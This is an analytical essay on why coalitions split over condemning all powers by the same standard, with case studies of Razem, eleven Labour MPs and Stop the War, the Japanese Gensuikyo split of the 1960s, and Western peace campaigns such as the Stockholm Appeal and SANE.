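The average threshold is 4.5 in the first coalition and 4.6 in the second, yet an outsider who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first was full of unhappy members and the second was solid. A coalition's collapse or survival is therefore weak evidence of whether most of its members wanted to leave. The second coalition is also more fragile than it looks. If its most committed member, with a threshold of 9, closes down for lack of money, the number of departures rises to two. Both members with a threshold of 2 then leave, and everyone else follows.

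An organiser applying this model would ring the second most worried member as soon as the most worried one resigns. But the model is an illustration, not evidence of how coalitions behave. Nobody seems to have measured the thresholds of a real coalition's members. The model gives every departure equal weight, although a national union federation leaving would matter far more than a local group leaving. It also leaves out the conversations members have with each other before they decide. And members may all leave on the same day because the same thing happened to each of them, not because they imitated each other.

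### Razem and the two internationals

Razem, a small Polish left-wing party, ended its partnerships with two international organisations of the left on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. They were Progressive International, a worldwide network, and DiEM25, a European movement. Razem announced the decision on Twitter the next day, citing the organisations' failure "to explicitly condemn Russian imperialism and support Ukrainian sovereignty" (reproduced in Broszkowski, 2022).

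In its resolution on the invasion, Razem (2022) held Putin's regime solely responsible and dismissed the complaints about NATO as a pretext. The party wanted weapons sent to Ukraine, and wanted Poland to base its defence on NATO and the European Union.

The two organisations' statements partly support the complaint. DiEM25's undated *Stop the War in Ukraine* demanded an end to "Putin's invasion" and the return of Russian troops to base. It also blamed the war on "geopolitical games between Putin and NATO" and did not mention Ukraine's sovereignty. Progressive International's leadership met in emergency session on 4 March, after Razem had left. Its *Statement from the Cabinet on the war in Ukraine* (2022) condemned a "brutal invasion", supported a universal right to self-determination, and called for moves to dismantle alliances like NATO.

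Both organisations' statements did criticise Russia. Zofia Malisz, who works on Razem's international relations, later made the broader accusation that progressive organisations, including ones Razem had belonged to, "kept silent right up to and after the invasion" (Malisz 2023, in *Razem*). If she meant that they had no public position on it, these two statements contradict her. The reason Razem gave at the time was narrower and is better supported. Neither organisation had blamed Russia alone or backed Ukraine's sovereignty in the terms Razem wanted.

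Of the four claims, Razem's was closest to a claim about who benefits. In a press release, Razem called anything less than united support for Ukrainian sovereignty "complicity in the Russian imperialist project". That is a severe accusation against former allies, but it is a judgement about the effect of their position, and Razem could make it without alleging that Moscow gave them orders or money.

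The other side thought Razem was applying the double standard. Erik Edman, DiEM25's political director, told Broszkowski that some eastern comrades were less ready to oppose NATO's imperialism as well as Russia's. In *My reply to the Charge of Westsplaining Eastern Europeans*, Varoufakis (2022) answered critics who accused him of "westsplaining", or explaining Eastern Europe to the people who live there. He wrote that he had grown up under a Greek dictatorship that NATO worked with, while Poles had lived under a Soviet-backed one, so each was naturally quicker to see a different danger. He also pointed out that nobody can test whether Russia would have invaded if NATO had not expanded. He is right. Claims of benefit usually have this problem, but so does his own view that NATO's expansion helped bring on the war.

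Razem left four days after the invasion, which gave it little time to raise complaints first, but Broszkowski's interviewees described older grievances. Kinga Stanczuk, a former Razem board member, recalled a conference in Copenhagen where she objected to an account of the European Union by a speaker from the German party Die Linke. She was told this showed why "our Eastern European friends need to be taught democracy". The story is evidence of how the western left could treat eastern colleagues, though not of how DiEM25 ran its own meetings. People who have had that sort of answer for years may not bother to complain again.

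A rival organisation took almost two years to form. On 8 March 2022 Razem met left-wing parties from Finland, Lithuania, the Czech Republic and Romania in Warsaw, together with the Ukrainian group Social Movement. Eight parties and groups, including one from Denmark, signed Razem's *European left solidarity with Ukraine* (2022), which supported sending Ukraine military equipment and cancelling its foreign debt. In January 2024 six parties and movements launched the Central Eastern European Green Left Alliance (LINKS, *Central Eastern European Green Left Alliance formed (plus founding statement)*). Four of the six had signed the 2022 statement, but the Finnish and Danish parties were not among the founders.

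Progressive International and DiEM25 don't seem to have lost most of their members, and Broszkowski names no other party that left with Razem. Both organisations kept calling for Russian troops to leave. In May 2022 Varoufakis and two other Progressive International council members launched a declaration that demanded an urgent withdrawal, according to Common Dreams (2022). DiEM25's members later approved a peace plan in an online vote, by 85% to 15%, under which Russian forces would withdraw to the lines of 24 February and Ukraine would stay militarily neutral. Hirschman's point about early leavers would predict this result, but a majority might easily have voted the same way if Razem's supporters had stayed.

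The case is consistent with the hypothesis about groups with the most to lose at home, but it is only weak evidence for it. Malisz said that the vast majority of Poles want NATO's protection, and that even the word "socialism" had been a liability in Poland since the 1990s. A left-wing party there had good reason to fear looking soft on Moscow. But Razem's leader, Adrian Zandberg, also warned that an attack on Ukraine might be followed by attacks on the Baltic states and Warsaw. That belief would give a party a reason to leave even if staying would lose it no votes.

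### Eleven Labour MPs and a letter from the whip

On 18 February 2022, six days before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Stop the War Coalition published a statement. The coalition called for a diplomatic settlement between the two countries, asked NATO to stop expanding eastwards, rejected the idea that NATO is a defensive alliance and criticised Britain for sending arms to Ukraine. Eleven Labour MPs signed. On 24 February, after the invasion had begun, Labour's chief whip wrote to them, and all eleven withdrew their signatures.

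Signing had not made the MPs members of the coalition, so all they had to do to leave was withdraw their names. LabourList (2022), a news site that covers the Labour Party, understood that they did so because they thought they would lose the whip if they refused. An MP who loses the whip is out of the parliamentary party and normally can't stand as its candidate at the next election.

Labour's public criticism of the Stop the War Coalition was mostly about whom its campaigning helped. Earlier that month Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had written that such groups were naive at best, and that at worst they "actively give succour to authoritarian leaders" (quoted in LabourList, *Starmer issues defence of NATO and criticises “naive” Stop the War Coalition*, 2022). Andrew Murray of Stop the War replied in *Starmer’s attacks on Stop the War falsify our policy* (2022) that Starmer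 had misrepresented its policy, and that the coalition wanted a European security arrangement that no single power would dominate.

Other people accused the MPs of more than benefiting Russia. A radio presenter called them "fifth columnists", which implies that they were working for the enemy, and the Conservative leader in Coventry called one of them, Zarah Sultana, an "agitator for Putin's Russia". Neither offered any evidence that Russia had directed or paid the MPs. Sultana had unequivocally condemned Putin's actions. She also received a death threat, according to LabourList's *MP gets death threat after “dangerous” accusations over Ukraine statement* (2022).

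The timing doesn't show whether the eleven changed their minds or gave in, because the invasion and the whip's letter came on the same day. Diane Abbott gave the first explanation. She told the BBC that the letter they had signed was written before Russia invaded and had been "superseded by events", and that the signatories "were happy to take our names off". That is plausible, since a call for diplomacy to prevent a war goes out of date when the war starts. In the same interview, quoted in LabourList's *Diane Abbott* (2022), she also complained that the Labour left was now being told it couldn't support Stop the War, which it had been free to do under Tony Blair during the Iraq war.

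A better test uses signatories who saw the same invasion but did not face the same threat. Jeremy Corbyn and Claudia Webbe sat as independents, so they had no whip to lose, and Mick Whelan, the general secretary of the train drivers' union, was not an MP. LabourList reported that none of the three had removed their names. This strongly suggests that pressure caused the withdrawals, and it fits the idea that people with the most to lose leave first. But three people are a small comparison group, and Corbyn had once chaired the coalition, so he was likely to be among the last to leave anyway.

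Letters from the party whip may explain the eleven withdrawals more simply than a cascade of the kind Granovetter described. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Labour MP removes name from Stop the War letter* (2022) reports a party briefing that the whip had written to all eleven, so each had a reason to withdraw even if the other ten had stayed.

Some of the MPs may have come to disagree with the coalition as well. John McDonnell, one of the eleven, stayed away from a Stop the War rally in early March, saying that arguments about his attendance would distract from helping Ukrainians. The leadership said it would not remove the whip for attendance alone but would look closely at what people said there, according to LabourList's *John McDonnell will not attend Stop the War event* (2022). His absence therefore doesn't tell us much about his opinions. A year later he condemned the coalition hours before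 its London march, according to COI-IWC (2023), a partisan left-wing site that was hostile to him for it. The marchers' banner opposed both the Russian invasion and NATO, so if the report is accurate, he was by then rejecting a campaign that criticised both sides.

More balanced wording would probably not have kept the eleven names on the list in 2022. Days after the withdrawals, Starmer told Labour's MPs that the party had no place for "false equivalence between the actions of Russia and the actions of NATO". He was objecting to criticising both powers by the same standard, which is how a campaign would normally try to show that it serves neither.

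## Taking a position on every country's conduct: the Japanese split of 1961 to 1965

Starmer objected to a campaign that criticised Russia and NATO alike. Sixty years earlier, Japanese Socialists and trade unionists had the opposite complaint. They walked out of a peace movement because its leaders couldn't agree to condemn Soviet nuclear tests in the same terms as American ones. The movement had collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons, and the disagreement split it in two.

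### From a tuna boat to a national council

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of radiation sickness that September. In the spring, housewives in Tokyo's Suginami district had started a petition against hydrogen bombs, and local councils, women's federations and youth groups carried it across the country. Gensuikyo, the council that grew out of the petition, counts over 32 million signatures. Koike and Wang (2023), in *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty*, give more than 35 million.

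The petition had support from left and right. The secretary of the Suginami campaign said the conservative Liberal Party and the Communist Party had worked hardest for it. The first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs opened in Hiroshima on 6 August 1955 with a congratulatory speech from the prime minister. Six weeks later, campaigners founded Gensuikyo, the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs.

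Survivors of the two atomic bombings told their stories at that conference, many for the first time. A year later they founded their own national confederation, Nihon Hidankyo, which soon joined Gensuikyo and moved its Tokyo office into Gensuikyo's premises. Hidankyo also depended on Gensuikyo for money. In 1957 it received 1.09 million yen from Gensuikyo and 2,600 yen in membership fees, according to *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions* (Naono, 2023), the most careful account of the survivors' part in the split.

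The organisations in this history have similar names and different political allies.

| Organisation | Founded | Political allies | Tests by "any nation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensuikyo | 1955 | All parties at first, the Communists after 1963 | Divided until the split |
| Nihon Hidankyo | 1956 | Members from every camp | Dropped the phrase in 1966 |
| Kakkin | 1961 | Democratic Socialists, with some conservatives | Opposed nuclear arms in any country |
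| Gensuikin | 1965 | Socialist Party and the Sohyo union federation | Opposed them all |

Koike and Wang trace the split to the movement's beginning. Some activists cared most about *haba*, the breadth of the movement's support, and others about *suji*, its political line. The two groups could work together in the early years because the petition demanded little beyond a ban on the bomb.

### The first departures

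In 1959 the Japanese government was negotiating a revision of its security treaty with the United States, and Gensuikyo joined the leadership of the national campaign against it. Those in favour of joining argued that the treaty could lead to nuclear weapons in Japan and so to new victims. But many of Gensuikyo's supporters had signed up to oppose the bomb and had no settled view of the treaty. At a preparatory meeting for the World Conference, a delegate from the national women's federation asked the organisers to leave the treaty out because most of the federation's members didn't know enough about it.

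The governing Liberal Democratic Party retaliated. In July 1959 the Hiroshima prefectural assembly, which the party controlled, cut off its subsidy for that year's World Conference. The cabinet then agreed that other local authorities should stop paying too, and party leaders talked of setting up a "second Gensuikyo". About 20,000 people came to the conference anyway. The 1960 conference's declaration was the first to attack "American imperialism" by name.

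Conservatives left the movement over the treaty, and so did the Democratic Socialists, a new party from the Socialist Party's right wing. Its leader, Suehiro Nishio, had taken 30 members of parliament with him. Time reported that he accused the Socialist left of being "proCommunist and anti-American while pretending to be neutralist". In November 1961 the Democratic Socialists and an allied union federation launched a rival council, Kakkin.

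Naono's account shows that *Split in the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs I*, a newspaper history (Okahata, 1995), is wrong to credit Socialist Party members with founding Kakkin. The Socialist Party stayed in Gensuikyo for nearly two years after Kakkin was founded. It had fought the security treaty alongside the Communists, so sympathy for the American side can't explain its later walkout.

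Kakkin promised to oppose nuclear armament in any country and to keep politics out of the movement. But Naono notes that Liberal Democrats were among its officers and advisers. Kakkin therefore had party ties similar to Gensuikyo's.

### The Soviet tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in the autumn of 1958. In August 1961 the seventh World Conference resolved to condemn any government that started again as an "enemy of peace and humanity". Naono thinks the resolution's drafters probably had the United States in mind. On 30 August, about two weeks after the conference closed, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

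Gensuikyo took until 2 September to respond. It expressed "strong opposition" but also mentioned the harsh international conditions that might have forced the Soviet government to act. This response was much milder than the resolution required.

The Socialists and Sohyo, the largest union federation, held that the movement should oppose nuclear tests by any nation. At a Hidankyo meeting that September, some survivors called such tests "inhumane evils". On this view, a government's reasons for testing make no difference to people exposed to the fallout. Opposing all tests was also the more natural position for a movement that began after an H-bomb test contaminated a fishing boat.

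The Communist Party held that a socialist country tested in self-defence, and that it was wrong to equate its tests with those of an imperialist power. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and still kept bases there. The Communists saw it as the main source of war in the world and believed a Soviet bomb helped to restrain it. They therefore thought a protest that blamed both powers equally would mislead people about who threatened them.

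The Communists had a serious point about responsibility, since a slogan against all tests leaves out who began the arms race and who has bases in whose country. But their argument depended on the Soviet government's intentions, which a member of a women's group in Hiroshima could not check. It would also excuse tests by any government the speaker trusted.

The eighth World Conference, in Tokyo in August 1962, refused to protest to the Soviet Union. The Socialist and union delegates walked out, and Gensuikyo almost stopped working.

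### A majority vote and a compromise

In February 1963 the Socialists and their allies, who had a majority in Gensuikyo's leadership, tried to settle the matter by issuing a statement that made opposition to tests by any country a principle of the organisation. Thirteen member and affiliated bodies backed it. Makoto Kitanishi, a political scientist who became a deputy leader of the Hiroshima branch, said in Nishimoto's *My Life* that the majority also voted to exclude anyone who disagreed, which he called an "exclusion theory". He thought a popular movement could contain different opinions about Soviet tests, and he objected to making one of them a condition of membership.

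The vote did not end the dispute. The Communist Party rejected the statement and attacked the Socialists and Sohyo by name. At a board meeting the following week, the directors resigned together, and Gensuikyo cancelled its rally for the ninth anniversary of the Bikini test.

The majority's authority was also open to question because Gensuikyo treated large organisations and individuals alike. Its income came almost entirely from World Conference attendance fees. When a union leader in the Hiroshima branch said he spoke for 120,000 members, Kitanishi reflected that he himself had only a wife and son behind him and wasn't sure whose side they were on. Under this structure, the camps could disagree over whether a vote was democratic or a takeover.

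Branches outside Tokyo tried to rescue the next conference. In Yamaguchi, near Hiroshima, the two parties got on reasonably well, and the Hiroshima academics were not quarrelling either. Ichiro Moritaki, who led both the Hiroshima branch and Hidankyo, told the national leadership in May that the conference would go ahead "because we must". A Sohyo official replied that it was arrogant to suppose the branches could change minds in Tokyo, and pointed out that the unions could withdraw their local people with one order. In June the parties and the unions nevertheless agreed to hold the conference in August.

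In late July, American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The Socialists and Communists disagreed about this too. The Socialists welcomed the treaty as a result of the movement's work, while the Communists took a view close to China's and called it an illusion. Kitanishi thought China was right that the treaty would protect the three countries' monopoly on nuclear weapons. Some union representatives wanted to make praise for the treaty another principle of the movement, which would have added a second principle that the Communists did not accept.

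Moritaki drafted the keynote speech with Kiyoshi Sakuma, a colleague sympathetic to the Communists. They replaced "opposition to nuclear tests by any nation" with the clumsier "any kind of nuclear test of any nation", and they praised the treaty. Kitanishi, quoted in a later part of Nishimoto's *My Life* (2013), disliked the result but accepted it because the opening was close. At least in English, the new phrase covers every test that the old one did. It avoided a slogan that had become a sign of party loyalty, but the Communists still could not endorse it without condemning Soviet tests.

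Other speeches were cut more heavily, including the one Akihiro Takahashi was due to give for the survivors. His draft opposed testing by any nation. Shimotaka reports in *Nihon Hidankyo’s path to Nobel Peace Prize, Part 3* that officials of the organisation had it changed, and that Takahashi later described what he read out as "extremely empty".

### The evening of 5 August 1963

The day before the opening, the national board handed control of the conference to the Hiroshima branch. Both sides hurried to bring in supporters, and the Communists brought far more. The Socialists expected to lose votes in the separate working meetings, so they proposed a one-day rally without them. The Hiroshima organisers refused.

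Shortly before the opening, Sohyo decided to boycott the conference without telling its hosts. Its members, who had been responsible for security in the Peace Memorial Park, left too. About 60 students occupied the space in front of the memorial to the dead until police carried them away. Moritaki read his speech, including the words about any nation, and some of the remaining audience booed him. The next day 7,000 supporters of the Socialists and Sohyo held their own rally elsewhere in the city. The Hiroshima branch handed the conference back to the national body, which passed a resolution against American imperialism and removed Kitanishi's appeal for patient discussion.

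Kitanishi thought the unions left because they were outnumbered and feared the conference would overturn their position. *The Japanese Communist Party, 1955* (Taylor, 1964), a study for the Central Intelligence Agency, instead attributes the walkout to insults between the Soviet and Chinese delegates. Both probably happened, but Kitanishi's seems the better explanation of the walkout, because he helped to run the conference and his account fits the Socialists' last-minute attempt to shorten it. The unions had also been arguing with the Communists about nuclear tests for two years by then, so they had reason to leave even without the insults.

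### Moscow and Beijing change places

The Soviet and Chinese governments were by now competing for the loyalty of communist parties and peace groups around the world. The Japanese Communist Party declared itself neutral, but Taylor didn't believe it. He noticed that its newspaper had printed in full a Chinese attack on a speech by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, but had cut most of the criticism of China from the speech itself. Meanwhile, the Soviet side pressed left-wing Japanese bookshops not to stock Chinese periodicals, and Beijing responded by offering the periodicals cheaply. The CIA was not a neutral observer of Japanese communism, but anyone with copies of the newspaper could check Taylor's claims about it.

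In 1961, the principle of opposing tests by any nation had been awkward mainly for Moscow. After the test ban treaty, the Soviet government could present itself as an opponent of atmospheric tests, while China refused to join and exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964. The principle was now more awkward for Beijing, and the argument that tests by socialist countries were defensive suited China at least as well as it had suited the Soviet Union.

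The Soviet peace officials therefore withdrew from Gensuikyo's tenth World Conference in 1964 and attended a rival one, which Moritaki's allies in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Shizuoka had organised. On 1 February 1965 the movement's Socialist and union wing founded Gensuikin, the Japan Congress against A- and H-Bombs. The people who had left Gensuikyo over Soviet tests now had Soviet support, and the Communists who had defended those tests accused Moscow of wrecking the movement.

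The Communist newspaper Akahata set out the accusation at length in *On Interventions in and Subversive Activities Against the Democratic Movements* (June 1965). It claimed that Soviet officials had secretly encouraged the leaders of the split and had promised one of them material aid. It also complained that the World Peace Council, an international body close to Moscow, had let people from Gensuikin join in planning a congress in Helsinki as delegates of Sohyo but had turned Gensuikyo away. A conference of African and Asian solidarity groups in Ghana, however, had voted to support Gensuikyo's next gathering.

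The complaints about conferences concern public events, so other participants could confirm or deny them. But Akahata, the newspaper of one side in the quarrel, offered only its own word for the secret contacts and the promise of aid. A state publisher in Beijing then reissued the article in English, plainly amplifying a peace movement's dispute for the government's own purposes. This doesn't show that Beijing directed the Japanese party or that Moscow caused the split of 1963, though Soviet help for the breakaway group may well have made a reunion harder.

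### How the survivors' confederation held on

Hidankyo had members in all these camps, and its quarrel lasted longer than Gensuikyo's. In August 1962, eleven prefectural associations proposed that it leave Gensuikyo or join Kakkin. The Oita association left the following month. A rival survivors' organisation, led by a Liberal Democratic councillor in Hiroshima, was already receiving relief money from Kakkin. After the disastrous conference of 1963, Hidankyo's board argued for almost ten hours about whether to leave Gensuikyo, then put off the decision because it thought a vote would split the confederation.

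Many of the associations' grievances against Gensuikyo had little to do with Soviet tests. Some felt that it had used survivors as exhibits, neglected their medical needs and distributed donations unfairly. Naono found that the Iwate and Fukuoka associations, which argued to the end for staying, had received substantial help from Gensuikyo's local branches. Those in Kyoto and Shiga, which wanted to leave early, had not received such help when they were being founded. An association's position on leaving therefore depended partly on whether Gensuikyo had given it practical help, such as paying for health checks.

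Chinese donations for the relief of survivors made up 60% of Hidankyo's budget in 1959 and 75% in 1960. An opponent could have used those figures to allege foreign control. But the donations don't seem to have had much influence, since Hidankyo never adopted China's position on tests and eventually left the council that leaned towards it.

Hidankyo usually decided by consensus, but in February 1965 its board voted on whether to hold a vote, and then voted to leave Gensuikyo. Moritaki presented the move as neutral, but his critics pointed out that he had become one of Gensuikin's representatives four weeks earlier. The board didn't meet again for over a year.

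The confederation recovered in June 1966. Moritaki won the first contested election for its leadership by 26 votes to 16 against a director of Gensuikyo, and his opponents accepted the result. In return, Hidankyo dropped its opposition to testing by any nation and its support for the test ban treaty from its policy, and put its effort into a relief law for survivors. Even Oita had joined the campaign for that law after leaving. Parliament passed one in 1994, but without the state compensation that survivors had asked for.

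Staying neutral did not hold the Japan–Soviet Society together. Akahata reports that this friendship association, which had Socialist and Communist members, decided unanimously in early 1964 not to take a side on the test ban treaty, and that by the following spring some of its leaders had formed two rival societies. Akahata blames Soviet interference, but the society also differed from Hidankyo in a simpler way, because it existed for friendship with the Soviet Union. When its members fell out over Soviet policy, it had no other work to turn to that was comparable to Hidankyo's. Hidankyo could leave the dispute alone because its members needed a law from the Japanese government.

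Hidankyo was also united only at the national level. Its Hiroshima branch split in June 1964 into two groups that kept the same name. They were still separate in December 2024, though they present joint demands to the prime minister each August. Kobayashi (2023), in *12 days until Hiroshima Summit*, also found them collecting signatures together for the nuclear ban treaty. Some survivors left the movement altogether. Yoshiko Takano, who had spoken at the early conferences, left because she thought other people were using the survivors' appeals for their own ends. She refused interviews for decades until she talked to Nishimoto (2006) for *The A-bomb Survivors’ Movement*.

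### Reunions that didn't last

The two councils spent the next decade arguing over which was legitimate. A retired American admiral asked one of Gensuikyo's organisers whether they were trying to ban nuclear weapons or just having a squabble (Okahata, *Split in the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs II*, 1995). In a 1975 newspaper poll cited by Koike and Wang, 77% of people supported Japan's policy of having no nuclear weapons on its soil, but 41% were interested in the movement against them and 50% were not. The split is probably one reason the policy had more support than the movement had interest. But without a similar poll from before 1963, we can't tell how much interest was lost because of the split, and the fear after Bikini would have faded somewhat anyway.

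In May 1977 Moritaki met Nobuo Kusano of Gensuikyo, with Buddhist monks as intermediaries, and they agreed to merge the two organisations by the end of the year. Juro Ikeyama, a senior official of Gensuikin, thought a merger was impossible and wanted the groups to keep their own campaigns and cooperate where they agreed. Yoshikiyo Yoshida of Gensuikyo argued for full unity. Ikeyama resigned in 1977 when his colleagues kept him out of the talks. Yoshida had to leave in 1984 after his own side accused him of helping the enemy, and Kusano resigned the same year under threat of censure. The merger never happened, as Ikeyama had expected, and the joint conferences that had begun in 1977 ended after 1985.

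Later disputes were about other issues, such as nuclear power. Gensuikin had opposed it since the early 1970s, while Kakkin's members included unions at electricity companies. From 2005 the two groups held a joint rally in Hiroshima with Japan's main union confederation by avoiding the subject, which became harder after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Fujimura and Nozaki (2013) reported in *Split in peace groups, over nuclear energy, leads to three separate rallies* that a Gensuikin speaker at the 2012 rally said nuclear power and human beings could not coexist, and that the three organizations held separate events the next year. Gensuikin and Kakkin had both opposed nuclear weapons in every country since they were founded, but their agreement on that principle did not prevent the dispute over nuclear power.

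In July 2025 Gensuikyo, Gensuikin and Hidankyo published a joint appeal for the 80th anniversary of the bombings, the first by all three, according to The Japan Times. The appeal followed repeated talks between the two councils and called for wider public knowledge of what the bombs did, a modest demand for organisations whose founders had once shared an office. Marking Hidankyo's 70th anniversary in August 2026, Terumi Tanaka, a 94-year-old co-chair who saw its founding as a student, said that the survivors "will all be gone eventually" (Jiji Press' *Hidankyo Calls for Nuclear-Free World on 70th Anniv* (2026)).

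Koike and Wang think the split still had consequences in 2017, when other countries adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. They describe the Japanese movement as almost uninvolved in the treaty and argue that its collapse into party politics helped keep Japan out. The description seems overstated, since survivors' testimony was central to the case for the treaty, although the best-known voice for it, Setsuko Thurlow, was a survivor living abroad. The argument about Japan's absence is hard to establish, because Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, which Koike and Wang themselves accept as a reason for its refusal to sign. A united movement might have made that refusal politically harder at home, but their history largely stops in 1965 and doesn't trace how the split affected policy half a century later.

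### Whether an earlier rule would have helped

Gensuikyo had a rule about every country's conduct before the Soviet tests. Its conference of August 1961 had promised to condemn whoever resumed testing, but within a month the leadership had failed to apply the rule. The principle was clear, but nobody had settled who would issue the condemnation or how quickly, and some of those who voted for it may never have imagined using it against Moscow.

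Members would have had longer to get used to a rule adopted in 1955. But the Soviet Union was already testing hydrogen bombs then, so the Communists would have had to decide almost at once whether to accept the rule. If they had refused, the movement would have lost some of its best organisers at the start. If they had agreed, they might still have broken their word in 1961, but they would have found it harder to claim that the Socialists had invented the principle to get rid of them.

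An early rule would most likely make the split come sooner and be smaller. At the founding in 1955, there was no joint office to lock anyone out of and no relief fund to freeze, as Gensuikyo froze Hidankyo's in 1964. The Socialists tried to impose the principle eight years later, under threat of exclusion, on an opponent with enough supporters to fill a park. An AI coalition that intends to criticise Washington and Beijing by one standard could avoid some of this by asking prospective members to sign a criticism of something each government has already done, since the resolution of 1961 showed that agreement about hypothetical conduct is easy to get and means little.

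There is a good case that the quarrel was really about party control, rather than nuclear tests as assumed above. On 14 August 1961, more than two weeks before the Soviet announcement, the Socialist Party, Sohyo, the women's federation and the youth federation declared that they had no confidence in part of Gensuikyo's leadership. The Socialists left in 1963 when they found themselves outnumbered. Where the parties got on locally, as in Yamaguchi, activists saw no need for a split. The councils stayed separate long after the Soviet Union had stopped testing and ceased to exist. The Japan Times' *Nuke opponents feud over bombs vs power* (2013) still identified each council with its old party.

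Party rivalry doesn't explain the timing very well, however. The Socialists and Communists had been rivals throughout the 1950s and had still run Gensuikyo and the campaign against the security treaty together. At the end of August 1961, the movement had to say something in public about a Soviet act, and any statement would put one party in the wrong. The Soviet tests probably explain why the break came when it did, but no wording could repair it because of the party rivalry. Hidankyo's members had the same party loyalties and faced the same question. Most of them stayed together once they stopped requiring each other to answer it, but by then Gensuikyo had already split and they had a relief law to campaign for.

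## Answering a charge of foreign control: Western peace movements, 1950 to 1983

Members of Gensuikyo accused one another of serving Moscow or Beijing. In the West, the accusation came more often from politicians and newspapers. Peace campaigners could deny it, let others inspect their accounts, expel people or carry on regardless. Three campaigns against nuclear weapons responded in different ways, and the charge was much truer of some than of others.

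| Campaign | Truth in the charge | Reply | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Peace Council, from 1950 | Soviet officials directed it | Carried on | Vast signature counts, but independent groups grew up without it |
| SANE, 1960 | An unknown number of communists in New York chapters | Barred communists and withdrew the New York charters | Resentment in New York, and a second accusation from the Senate |
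| Nuclear freeze campaign, 1982 | Pro-Soviet groups joined a large rally for its cause, but didn't run the campaign | Denied it and demanded evidence | Ballot victories in 1982, decline after 1983 |

### The Stockholm Appeal

On 19 March 1950 an international committee of peace campaigners, meeting in Stockholm, issued an appeal for anyone in the world to sign. The committee demanded a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control, and declared that the first government to use them against another country should be treated as a war criminal. Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic weapons* (2026) reprints the text and names the French linguist Émile Benveniste as one of its signers. The committee became the World Peace Council that November, with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a committed communist, as its first president.

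The appeal named no country, and a pacifist could agree with every word of it, but a ban on atomic weapons alone would have weakened the United States more than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb less than seven months earlier, while the United States had a few hundred and relied on them to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe. But strict international control would have required inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Stalin's government had so far refused to accept.

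The organisers claimed an enormous response. *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, repeats an encyclopaedia's figure of about 500 million signatures, which would be a fifth of the world's population in 1950. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives 560 million "in Europe", including 10 million in France. That figure can't be right as stated, because it is roughly Europe's whole population at the time.

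Most of the signatures came from communist states, where signing was poor evidence of what people thought. Soviet footage listed in Net-Film's *Collection of signatures in the USSR for the Stockholm Appeal* (1950) shows the chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee signing first, followed by academicians, a singer, a worker and a collective farmer. The French signatures are harder to dismiss, because nobody there had to sign. If the figure of 10 million is roughly right, far more people in France signed the appeal than voted for the French Communist Party.

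The best official account of who ran the Council is an FBI report of March 1983, printed in the Congressional Record (1983). In it, the FBI said that a department of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee sent directives to international front organisations and arranged Soviet funding for their work. It described the Council as setting its priorities "at Soviet direction". The FBI was an opponent of the Council and was describing it as it was in the 1980s, but the Council's positions in 1950 already fitted that description.

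According to the Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, a sympathetic source, the Council's opening congress condemned the atom bomb and "the American invasion of Korea". It also rejected pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement, which gave independent pacifists little reason to join. North Korea's army had crossed the border first, so anyone who opposed war by every government would also have struggled to support the resolution on Korea.

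The Council's official allies kept to this position for decades. In January 1983 a Berlin newspaper published a letter from the head of the Soviet Peace Committee, who refused to attend a West Berlin conference held by the movement for European Nuclear Disarmament. He objected that the participants considered East and West equally responsible for the tension and wanted both powers' nuclear weapons out of Europe. That same month, East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had applied for permits to attend.

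Accusations of Soviet control don't seem to have changed how the Council worked. If Moscow was funding it, publishing its accounts would not have cleared it, and it could not have expelled the communists without expelling its president. It kept its large budget and its conferences, and according to Knowledge (XXG) it dominated the peace movement until the late 1950s. As a result, people came to associate campaigning for peace with communism.

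A congressional committee printed the names of the appeal's American sponsors, state by state. After that, other Americans who wanted to campaign against the bomb had to expect questions about ties to Moscow, even if they had never heard of Joliot-Curie.

### SANE and the Madison Square Garden rally

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began in June 1957, when Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker, called a meeting of 27 people from business, science, labour, literature and the church at a New York press club. They wanted an international ban on nuclear tests, and SANE quickly became the largest peace group in the United States, according to Pace University.

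SANE booked Madison Square Garden for a rally on 19 May 1960, its first event on that scale. The names in its booklet for the rally included the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther, the singer Harry Belafonte and the 1936 Republican presidential candidate Alfred Landon. Gensuikyo had enjoyed similarly broad support five years earlier.

Six days before the rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee held a hearing on whether communists had planned it. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted to know whether communists had infiltrated SANE, had subpoenaed one of the rally's planners, a member of SANE's West Side chapter. The catalogue entry for the subcommittee's *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960) describes the matter as "allegations".

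SANE's leaders chose to exclude communists and reorganise the New York chapters rather than fight Dodd. According to Pace University, they did so because they feared for the whole organisation and wanted the American establishment to take them seriously. In November the national committee terminated the New York charters and set up new neighbourhood committees. Existing groups had to reapply, which many resented.

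The following year, Cousins told The Harvard Crimson that SANE barred communists and also "anyone not free to apply the same standards of independent criticism to other countries". The first rule excludes people for belonging to a party, and the second excludes them for being unable to criticise the Soviet Union as they would criticise the United States.

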